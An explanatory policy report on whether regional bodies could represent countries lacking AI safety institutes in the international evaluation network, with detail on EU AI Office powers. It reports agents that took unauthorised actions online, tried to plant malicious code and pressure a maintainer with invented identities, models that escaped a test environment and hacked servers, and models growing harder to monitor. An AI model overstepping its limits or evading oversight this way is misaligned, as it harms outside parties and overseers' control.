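# Regional AI safety bodies: can groups of countries represent states without their own AI safety institutes?

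## What do AI safety institutes do, and which countries have none?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By late 2026 about a dozen governments had one in some form, counting the European Union as one government. Most governments have none. People in those countries use the same AI models as everyone else, but their governments cannot test for themselves what the models can do and have little say in how others test them. Some policy groups have proposed that such countries share a regional body, roughly as EU members do. Whether that would help depends on what the institutes do and what a country misses without one.

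### Testing, research and advice

The fullest list of functions comes from *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It identified nine functions in the public statements of ten governments. Most institutes planned to take on seven of them: technical research, building evaluation tools, testing AI systems, writing guidelines, publishing results, assembling groups of outside experts, and promoting common guidelines abroad. Far fewer planned to investigate breaches of domestic rules or encourage innovation. Elizabeth Kelly, who then directed the US institute, told CSIS that research, testing and guidance should inform one another. Even the more established institutes then had only 20 to 30 staff and budgets of around $10 million a year, though Britain's budget was far larger, at about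 £50 million.

Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Weaker models soon match the abilities of earlier frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading models with openly downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So a government with no special access to developers can still test models fairly close to the frontier if it has people who know how.

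An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The simplest kind is automated. According to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a program gives the model a fixed set of test items and scores each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another language model. The evaluator first decides what the test should measure, then picks an existing set of questions that fits, and then chooses the prompts, settings and scoring rules. After the run, someone checks the detailed results for errors and records enough about the method for another team to repeat it.

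Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, is the difficult part of testing. A model that fails a task with a careless prompt may pass with a better one, or with access to tools, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. This is the main reason institutes want common methods. Those methods were still at an early stage in 2026, when NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for comments on its draft guidance and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

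Testing is harder and riskier when the system is an agent that acts over many steps with tools and internet access. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents being evaluated by the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored what it did. Staff found the problem themselves and published it. A new team with a handful of staff could easily make the same mistake, since an experienced one did.

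### Why an institute is not a regulator

A typical AI safety institute can only report what it finds, while a regulator can demand information from a company, order it to change a product and punish a refusal. Of the ten governments that CSIS studied, only the EU had given the institute's job to a body with regulatory powers. That body is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

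Many people in the field think separation from regulators is an advantage. In Germany, which set up an institute in 2026, interest groups argued for a clear distance from regulators so that AI developers would trust the new body (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Wählisch stresses that an institute that relies on goodwill may hesitate to criticise a company whose models it wants to test next year, while the company can mention government testing in its own publications without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded. Both points seem right, because the institutes depend on the companies' cooperation.

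Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. If testers find a problem at this stage, the developer can still fix it or hold the model back. Britain has had more of this access than almost anyone, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models.

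The weakness of that position became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). An official explained, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration then changed its mind, and the institute regained access after 17 days (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

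### The Network

The institutes began to organise as a group at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. CSIS treats this statement as the founding text of the Network. Its aims were to make the institutes' work compatible and to build a common understanding of AI safety, but it did not specify how. Germany and Italy signed and seemed likely to join the Network, but that September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place in the initial group.

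The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement describes it as a forum for technical expertise and names four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Under inclusion, the members planned to share information and technical tools with countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". Nearly every commitment in the document includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

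A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's official notice of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change narrowed the group's stated purpose to the science of measuring AI systems. The notice contains nothing about adding more countries.

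In July 2026 members met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. It covers automated evaluations that use existing tests. According to the Australian summary, it excludes building new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluating agents, and studying how much a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. Much of what worries governments about frontier models falls under these excluded topics. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next round of work will give particular attention to agents.

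The same announcement gives the latest list of members, which is the same as the list at the launch. No public report of a change had appeared by early December 2026.

| Member | Body |
|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
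| Japan | Institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Kenya | No confirmed institute at the launch; Wählisch counts one in 2026 |
| Republic of Korea | Institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST |

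A finished national institute has never been a strict condition of membership. Shortly before the launch, CSIS noted that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly stated whether it would establish one, yet both became members. The mission statement allows this because it describes the members as AI safety institutes "and government mandated offices", a phrase that also covers the European Commission.

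### What members gain from a seat

The Network is a technical forum with no power to regulate AI companies or bind its members, and its guidance to evaluators is advisory. When CSIS examined its decision-making in 2024, members worked by consensus or opted in to particular projects because they had not agreed on another method.

Shared methods are the Network's most visible product and the benefit that least requires membership. Anyone can read the July 2026 guidance or download Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes already use. A government outside the Network could adopt both now with a few capable engineers.

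Joint work is harder for countries outside the network to take part in. The mission statement provides for joint testing exercises and for members to share results from their domestic evaluations. CSIS expected savings because ten institutes could divide up the research instead of each doing all of it. Running a test with an experienced institute is probably also the quickest way for a new one to learn how to do it.

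Members also learn things earlier. They discussed evaluation practice with companies and researchers in San Diego in early December 2025, and the AI Security Institute published the results about ten weeks later in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Outsiders probably lose less from this modest delay than from missing the discussion itself, including the doubts and failed attempts that seldom reach a published summary.

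The strongest reason to want a seat in the Network is influence over practice. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US body, CAISI, took part to advance practices that "reflect American values". It also notes that the emerging consensus matched much of CAISI's own work, including a draft guide then out for public comment. Five months later, the Network's first best-practice document built on that guide. A member that brings a worked-out draft has a large say in the result, and governments outside the Network have no chance to object. Members did agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from one place to another. But the ten members decide how much weight that principle gets against the other demands on an evaluator's limited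 time and money.

Companies give particular institutes access to unreleased models. A seat in the Network does not include that access, and Britain lost its access for 17 days while it was the Network's coordinator.

### The countries outside

Germany has an institute but no seat of its own in the international network. Its National Security Council decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. Pralle and colleagues describe it as a "virtual" institution for now, built around a core from two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. Its permanent legal form, location and exact scope are still undecided. Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that Germany wants the institute to join the network. The AI Office already takes part for the EU as a whole, so Germany is much less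 excluded than most countries without a seat.

India is hard to classify. Wählisch includes it among the countries with institutes. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article from October 2026, argues that India still needs one and will otherwise inherit other people's answers about what AI safety means for the developing world. The disagreement may be about how much staff and testing ability a body needs to count as an institute. On either view, India has no seat. The same month, in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), an official of the government's IndiaAI Mission called for wider consultation on AI safety rules, and a professor at IIT Jodhpur complained of a lack of home-grown benchmarks.

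India can also pursue its aims through direct talks with the United States. In July 2026 it was seeking access to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses an advanced model to find weaknesses in important software. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, said existing models could handle 60 to 70 per cent of the planned security testing in the meantime, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Few of the other countries outside the Network could expect the United States to take up such a request.

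Far more countries have neither an institute nor a seat. Italy appears to be one of them, since it signed the Seoul Statement but is not on Wählisch's list. As an EU member, it at least has the AI Office. Ethiopia is also not on the list and has no equivalent. The Network has no members from Latin America. Kenya is its only African member and Singapore its only Southeast Asian one, and neither has a mandate to speak for its neighbours.

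Some of these governments are turning to other international bodies. In July 2026 Ethiopia became one of 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Its declared aims are international cooperation and global governance of AI in general. It gives its members a part in international discussions of AI, but it is not a working group of testers.

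The Network could admit more countries, which CSIS favoured in principle, partly because developing countries might notice risks that the existing members and their companies had missed. But CSIS also worried that a larger group would be slower and find agreement harder, and that members without technical staff would add to the costs but contribute little to the work. It suggested asking applicants to show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and reaching other countries through partnerships with organisations such as the OECD. A country with no institute would find it very hard to pass that test alone, which led to the idea of applying jointly with its neighbours.

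## What would it mean for a regional body to represent a country?

A regional body is an organisation or network through which several countries act together on AI safety. Several policy researchers suggested in 2024 that such bodies could hold seats in the Network, but only in outline. Negotiating for member governments is a very different job from testing AI models for them, and a regional body might do only one of the two.

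### The 2024 proposals

Experts were discussing the idea by July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports on a small closed workshop that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held on what the institutes should do at home and abroad. The memo's summary lists "the potential formation of regional AISIs" among the workshop's takeaways, questions and tradeoffs, but does not recommend forming any.

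Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) gave a reason for regional institutes in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary published that November by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They argued that global coordination has benefits because dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks could reach any country, but that if every country created an institute just to join the Network, much of the money might pay for duplicate work. They mentioned regional institutes as a possible compromise in one parenthetical sentence and credited the idea to others.

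The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published a report on how to organise the Network, *Weaving a Safety Net*, and summarised it for the OECD's AI policy site in *Safer together*. *Safer together* calls the EU's inclusion a model for "regional AISIs", groups of countries that work together to gain representation without founding their own institutes. It says the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could bring the Network more diverse perspectives, and predicts that early engagement will make the resulting governance "inclusive and resilient".

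More countries would clearly make the Network more inclusive. The claim about resilience is harder to accept, because *Safer together* also warns that institutes that rely too much on one another for critical safety work could be seriously harmed if a diplomatic quarrel ended the cooperation. Ten countries that all depend on one regional body run the same risk.

Neither the IAPS commentary nor The Future Society's summary explains who would appoint a region's delegate, how the members would agree on instructions, who would pay, or what would happen when a member disagreed. The EU had answers to most of these questions before the Network existed, because its members had given it law-making powers, a civil service and a budget decades earlier. Other regions therefore cannot simply copy what it did in 2024.

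### Four meanings of "represent"

People use the word "represent" loosely. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) predicted that Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and the EU's AI Office would both "represent their jurisdictions" at the Network's first meeting. Singapore's government would be sending one of its own agencies, while the AI Office would attend on behalf of 27 countries, including France, which also had its own seat.

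Most obviously, representing a country means speaking for it. To do this, a regional body needs a mandate, which is the authority its member countries give it to speak or act for them, within set limits. A well-informed delegate without a mandate may still be useful in a technical discussion, but cannot tell the other participants what the region's governments want.

A regional body can also send drafts and news to its members and bring their problems to the Network, which requires neither a common position nor much money. This is probably more useful than it sounds. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the Network's three published joint testing exercises and found that in the latest one, on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institution belonged to the Network when it tested models in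 Telugu and Hindi. A South Asian contact with a list of native-speaking researchers might have helped, even without the authority to speak for anyone.

Doing technical work for members is a separate role. A regional laboratory could test a model in its members' languages and send them the results, while each government kept its own foreign policy on AI.

The fourth meaning is that members must follow what the body agrees. This requires a treaty or other law. The Network's advisory guidance does not require such binding power, but it matters a great deal if a region also wants common rules for AI companies.

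### Four forms a regional body could take

A country can be represented regionally in several ways, which differ in what they can do for it. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, while ASEAN AI Safe, which Southeast Asian states declared in October 2025, is a voluntary network. A national institute may also informally represent its neighbours, as outsiders sometimes expect of Kenya and Singapore, or a non-government expert body may gather a region's views.

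| Form | Speak for members | Pass information | Do technical work | Bind members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with legal powers | Yes, within its powers | Yes | Yes, with enough staff | Yes, within its powers |
| Voluntary network with a secretariat | Only where members agree | Yes, its easiest task | Only if members supply people or money | No |
| One national institute | Only if neighbours ask it to | If it chooses to | Yes, after its own government's work | No |
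| Non-government expert body | No | Yes, but it may miss government meetings | Yes, with funding | No |

An office with legal powers can do the most and is the hardest to create, because governments must first agree to give up some control. A voluntary network can start with a declaration and a few staff, but its secretariat cannot take a position on any question that its members have not settled.

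Relying on a neighbour's institute is the quickest option, particularly if that institute already has a seat in the Network. But its staff answer to their own government. According to NIST, the US body will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", and there is no reason to expect Kenya or Singapore to put their neighbours' interests first. A neighbouring country that disagrees has no formal way to object. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is already in the Network but still proposes a new institute as a hub for the whole continent, partly to bring African priorities into global discussions.

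Expert bodies can be good at finding out what people in a region think. For Brookings' *AI safety governance the Southeast Asian way*, AI Safety Asia held six roundtables with government officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. This kind of consultation could give a delegate better information than ten brief letters from ministries, but it does not commit any government to anything.

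A region could combine these forms, for instance by pairing a secretariat with a university laboratory. It would then have to decide who does what, especially if one of its members already has an institute. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sorted possible dealings between the AI Office and the British institute into four levels in *Looking ahead*: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. They suggest that other regional arrangements could use the same framework. For example, a Southeast Asian body might collaborate with Singapore's institute on language tests but work separately on matters related to national security.

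### From a national view to national action

A country can have a real say in the Network's coming work on AI agents through a regional body only if its government forms a view, the body's members combine their views into a mandate, a delegate negotiates on that basis and reports back, and the government then uses the result. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Representation may fail at the start in the countries that most need it. A ministry with no technical staff is unlikely to have an opinion on how many attempts an AI agent should get at a task. The regional body can send an explanation with the draft, but a government that depends on this explanation will probably just repeat the body's opinion. The body then appears to have instructions from its members, when it wrote them itself.

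Combining members' views takes time. The Network took only about seven months to turn its San Diego discussions into finished guidance. In that time, a regional body whose ministers met once a year could have instructed its delegate at most once. Ministers could avoid this problem by agreeing on broad aims in advance and leaving the details to a technical committee, but the broader the aims, the less they would restrain the delegate.

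Sharing a seat also risks watering down the states' position twice. Adan, Guest and Araujo worried that as the Network grew, its members might settle for the lowest common denominator. Ten states that share a seat have to compromise among themselves before their delegate negotiates with the other members. If the result is a fixed text, the delegate cannot respond when someone at the meeting offers a better one. Nearly all the other delegates answer to a single government and can get new instructions with a phone call.

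Reporting back raises a confidentiality problem. Adan, Guest and Araujo point out that AI companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared widely. Governments may also hold back findings on subjects such as cyberattacks. A delegate who reports to ten governments makes both problems worse, particularly if some of those governments have weak computer security. The other members could tell the delegate less, or they could share sensitive results on condition that the delegate doesn't pass them on, in which case the delegate would know something that the region's governments do not.

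Much of what a country without an institute needs is not very sensitive. The IAPS commentary lists evaluation software, advice on setting up an institute, definitions of an AI incident, and standards for deciding which models to test and for what. A regional body could pass all of this on with little risk.

The last failure occurs when a country doesn't use the guidance the Network produces. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guidance document, is addressed to third-party evaluators, who test models developed by others. A country without such evaluators can make little direct use of it. Its government could pay a university team to apply the guidance, or require companies that sell it AI systems to supply test results that follow it. If it does neither, the regional body's work may change nothing in that country, even if the body represented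 it well.

### Ten states and one seat

When members disagree, their common position depends on the decision rule, which is the method the group uses to settle it. In an invented case, ten states share a seat, and the Network is considering a new practice under which evaluators who use automated scoring would need native speakers to check a sample of the scores in each language they test. The existing guidance already recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Seven states favour the new practice because automated scorers work badly in their languages. Two oppose it because they expect to pay for the checkers, and one has no view.

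Under unanimity, the two opponents block the proposal and the delegate has no common position to present. If the rule requires every state to say yes, the state with no view also blocks it, perhaps just by not replying. Many organisations avoid this by treating silence as consent, but the two objections remain. The seven could offer to pay for the checkers, or agree to language weak enough that no state objects, which would probably only require adding "where appropriate".

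The seven win under a simple majority of the ten, which requires six votes, and under a two-thirds rule, which requires seven. A three-quarters rule requires eight, so the proposal needs the vote of the state with no view. If the rule counts only votes cast, however, seven out of nine is about 78 per cent and the proposal passes without that state. The result then depends on how the rule treats abstentions, which members setting up a regional body could easily overlook.

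Majority rule also means the delegate supports a practice on behalf of two governments that oppose it. They may not mind much, since they can ignore advisory guidance. But if they are often outvoted or pay a large share of the budget, they may leave a voluntary body.

A delegate who is free to decide could support the practice, oppose it or change it. Suppose Canada proposes to require the checks only for languages with more than five million speakers. The free delegate can accept immediately, while a delegate bound by either of the other rules might have to consult ten governments. But the free delegate might accept because of a personal opinion or the wishes of their own country, even if some of the seven states have languages with fewer than five million speakers. Members could reduce this risk by requiring a written explanation of each decision and keeping the right to replace the delegate.

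But the Network does not vote, so the ten states do not have to agree on one answer. The delegate could report that seven members want the checks, two object to the cost and one has not decided. People drafting guidance would learn more from this than from a yes or no, and might look for a cheaper way to do the checks, such as sharing native speakers between institutes. For advisory technical guidance, reporting the different positions seems better than requiring unanimity. Unanimity would be much easier to justify if the delegate were promising money or changes in the law.

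### Core, associate and observer members

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed dividing the Network's members into three tiers, as several other international organisations do. Core members would be countries with established institutes or equivalent national bodies. They would have full voting rights, lead working groups and use all shared resources, and in return they would help to run the Network and maintain strong cybersecurity. Countries whose government work on AI safety is only beginning would be associate members, who could join working groups and use some resources but not vote. Observers, including other countries, international organisations, universities and companies, would contribute expertise to particular projects.

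The scheme has no obvious place for a regional body. Read literally, it would make one an observer, because a regional body is an international organisation and only countries can be core members. Yet the EU was one of the ten initial members, and it would be strange to treat it as an outside expert. It would make more sense to base a regional body's status on what it can do. One with a clear mandate, competent testers and secure computers could be a core member, while one with only a small secretariat could start as a non-voting associate. If that secretariat represented ten governments, however, they would have no vote between them, while Singapore, for example, would have one.

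Voting could also leave some countries represented twice. France has its own seat and is an EU member. Kenya and Singapore could be in the same position if African and Southeast Asian bodies joined. The Network could let such countries keep both roles, or ask them to speak only for themselves and leave the regional seat to their neighbours. Keeping both roles would give them extra influence, but giving up the regional role could deprive the regional body of its most experienced members, whom it badly needs.

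Existing members might object to some of the countries that a regional seat would represent. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI governance initiatives and places the Network in a group whose membership is "values-based or regional". Those two principles can conflict, because a regional organisation usually admits states based on where they are. Its seat could therefore connect the Network to governments that current members would not have invited individually. Associate status, with limited access to shared resources, would be one way to manage this.

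Changing who runs the Network could also help it reach more countries. *Safer together* considered a permanent secretariat at the UN or the OECD, which could work with countries that have no institutes and collect contributions in proportion to national income. The expected drawbacks were slow procedures and less attention to frontier risks. The members have since made Britain the coordinator, which is closer to another option in the paper, a secretariat fixed in one country.

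The Network's members do not appear to have adopted tiers or any other membership rules. In 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies, with no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions. The November 2024 mission statement contains no such rules, nor do the December 2025 announcement of the new name and the AI Security Institute's account of the July 2026 meeting. A regional body that wanted to join would therefore have no application procedure to follow or standard to meet, and would have to persuade the current members to invite it. This informality will matter more if other forums start to depend on the Network. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that countries outside it, such as China, might feel excluded if the international AI summits relied on it heavily.

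### What a seat is worth without votes

The Network does not vote, so ten states that share a seat there lose less than they would in most international organisations, where sharing would usually mean giving up nine votes. They still send fewer people than ten separate delegations would. This reduces their influence, which comes mostly from doing the Network's work.

The joint testing exercises show how this happens. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, so they controlled both the rules of the test and the means of carrying it out.

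Kenya did more in each of the two later exercises. In the first of these, it labelled model responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the second, its staff created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Besides Kenya and the two leaders, Singapore and Britain, only one institute contributed new tasks. Kenyan researchers co-authored both reports. But the leaders ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own instruments, and there is no public record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

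Income alone does not explain the difference, because Canada has no documented model runs either. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, and they may have agreed to specialise. Even so, a member can add questions to a test without much control over how the test works.

In the agent exercise, the AI Office, the only regional body in the Network, ran tests that other institutes had designed. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues classify its role as "execution without design". So a large staff and legal powers at home did not automatically give the EU a leading part in these exercises.

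A new regional member could ask for better terms than Kenya had. The same paper recommends that every participant lead the work on at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring, and receive computing power and model access directly. It also recommends that participants have written access terms lasting several years, and that they be free to publish separately and to keep using the datasets and tools they helped build. Ten countries together could probably find enough language experts and researchers to lead a test of, for example, online fraud more easily than most of them could alone. They would need to bring those people to the Network, because a diplomat with a negotiated mandate cannot run the test.

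## How does the European Union represent its member states on AI safety?

France has its own seat in the Network, but the other EU member states depend on the European Commission, the EU's executive, to represent them. The Commission can do this mostly because member states gave it powers for other purposes, such as running a single market. Those powers give it strong authority over companies that sell AI models in Europe, but only weak authority over national security matters.

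### Why the EU can hold a seat

Article 47 of the Treaty on European Union gives the EU legal personality, so it can sign agreements, join organisations and go to court in its own name. Article 17 makes the Commission the EU's representative abroad, except in foreign and security policy and a few other cases. The 27 governments therefore did not have to create a procedure for choosing a delegate to the Network. The Commission also pursues AI safety through the G7, the G20 and the UN, where its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is seeking an international agreement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

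The Commission cannot always decide the EU's position alone. In *Council v Commission* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign an addition to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland, because the Council, where the member governments meet, had not approved the text. So the Commission can explain existing EU policy to the Network's other members, but it may need the governments' approval before signing a new commitment. The case concerned Swiss payments to EU countries, and it is unclear how far the ruling extends to technical guidance on testing AI.

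The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies directly in every member state. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission's officials can therefore describe one set of rules for these models without having to reconcile 27 national ones.

### Where that authority stops

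Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". In line with this, Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

The boundary depends more on a system's purpose than on the kind of danger. The AI Office can examine whether a commercial model would help criminals break into hospital computers, but it cannot inspect a system that an intelligence service uses only for national security. It also cannot force a government to reveal what its intelligence services know about a model, because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets states withhold information that they consider essential to their security.

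This is a serious gap for a body that represents countries on AI safety, because governments increasingly treat frontier models as a security matter. Germany's National Security Council decided to create the German institute, and the French prime minister's office for defence and national security helps run France's. If Britain found that a new model could disable power grids, it might well tell French and German security officials before telling the AI Office. A small member state would then have to rely on its own intelligence contacts.

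### One concern on its way from Latvia to the Network

Suppose officials in Latvia, which has no AI safety institute, discover that a popular model refuses to explain in English how to break into a water company's control system but gives clear instructions in Latvian.

They would probably start with their national authority. The AI Act requires each state to designate authorities that supervise AI products, and to name one as the single contact point. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight states had told the Commission about their contact points, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Even a fully staffed Latvian authority could not use the general-purpose rules to order the developer to fix the model. It could ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needed this for its own work, but the Commission could refuse.

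Latvia could also raise the matter in the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board met on 17 September and 18 November 2026, and its next meeting is likely to be in early March. A problem Latvia found in December could therefore wait three months for a full discussion, although an official could phone the AI Office in the meantime. The Commission does not have to follow the Board's advice.

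The scientific panel is a more technical route. It consists of up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), every EU country has one to three experts on the panel, and so do the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway. Members may not take instructions from anyone, so Latvian officials could send evidence to an expert from Latvia but could not tell that person what to do with it.

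The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 experts if all 60 vote. The panel needs the support of only a third of its members to ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. A fault that appears only in Latvian might not count as a risk at EU level. The officials would have a better chance if they could show that the same trick also worked in Estonian, Maltese and Irish.

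The AI Office can choose whether to act on an alert. According to *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the Commission "may" use its powers after informing the Board, and the AI Office must tell the Board about any measure it takes. The Act also requires the AI Office to consult the Board before evaluating a model. Latvia would therefore hear about a formal investigation, even if it could not start or stop one.

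The last step, from the AI Office to the Network, depends on practice, because no article of the Act requires the AI Office to take Latvia's problem to the Network, get a mandate from the Board before a Network meeting, or report back afterwards. The European Commission does describe the AI Office's job as ensuring a "coherent and effective European approach to AI at international level", and the Act lists international matters among the subjects on which the Board advises. If the AI Office did raise the problem, it would have to protect the developer's confidential information, so it might describe the fault only in general terms.

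The law thus guarantees Latvia a place in the European discussion and some information about what the AI Office does, but the AI Office decides what other Network members hear. This may be good enough when the issue is a fault in how models handle small languages, since the Network's members already accept that testers should consider different languages. It would be less satisfactory if Latvia disagreed with the AI Office about how to test models.

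### What the AI Office can make companies do

The obligations on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office had no formal powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Before then, it could only deal with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

| Power | What it allows | Known use by late November 2026 |
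|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers from a developer | First requests in August, more in the autumn |
| Evaluate a model | Test it, or appoint experts to do so, and demand the necessary access | None made public |
| Require measures | Order a developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None made public |
| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None made public |

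A change in the law that July, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), did not delay these powers. It amended the AI Act to make it simpler to apply. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. Those rules mostly concern particular uses of AI, whereas the Network's work concerns the underlying models. The AI Office now also enforces rules on prohibited AI practices, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

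The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where discussion is not enough. But its AI Office soon used the mildest of those powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

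A series of accidents tested the new system. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

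The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel's experts met Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions for the two companies in this investigation. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Few governments without an institute could have written such detailed questions, and even fewer could have expected the companies to answer them.

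It is less certain that the AI Office could punish the companies for these escapes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which makes the Hugging Face attack a grey area. One could reasonably argue that an attack on another company's live servers is no longer just a test, but nobody had settled the question by late 2026. If the exemption applies, the EU's legal powers are weakest before release, when testers would most like to find a problem.

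The AI Office's legal powers are still useful. It can demand access to models on the European market and fine a company that refuses, whereas Britain's institute depends on goodwill. The Office had not publicly used these powers by late November, and the threat will lose force if it never does. That month The Future Society and other groups published an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the information requests with the Act's stronger measures where necessary.

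### Staff and money

The AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people in late July. The difference may come from unfilled posts or a different way of counting.

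Forty people would be a respectable size for an AI safety institute, but the unit also has to supervise the companies, which involves reading their safety documents and preparing legal cases against firms with far more lawyers. The November open letter pointed out that the Act's most demanding rules depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including the results of the companies' own evaluations. Testing a frontier model properly can take a team weeks, so a unit of this size will be able to examine very few models closely.

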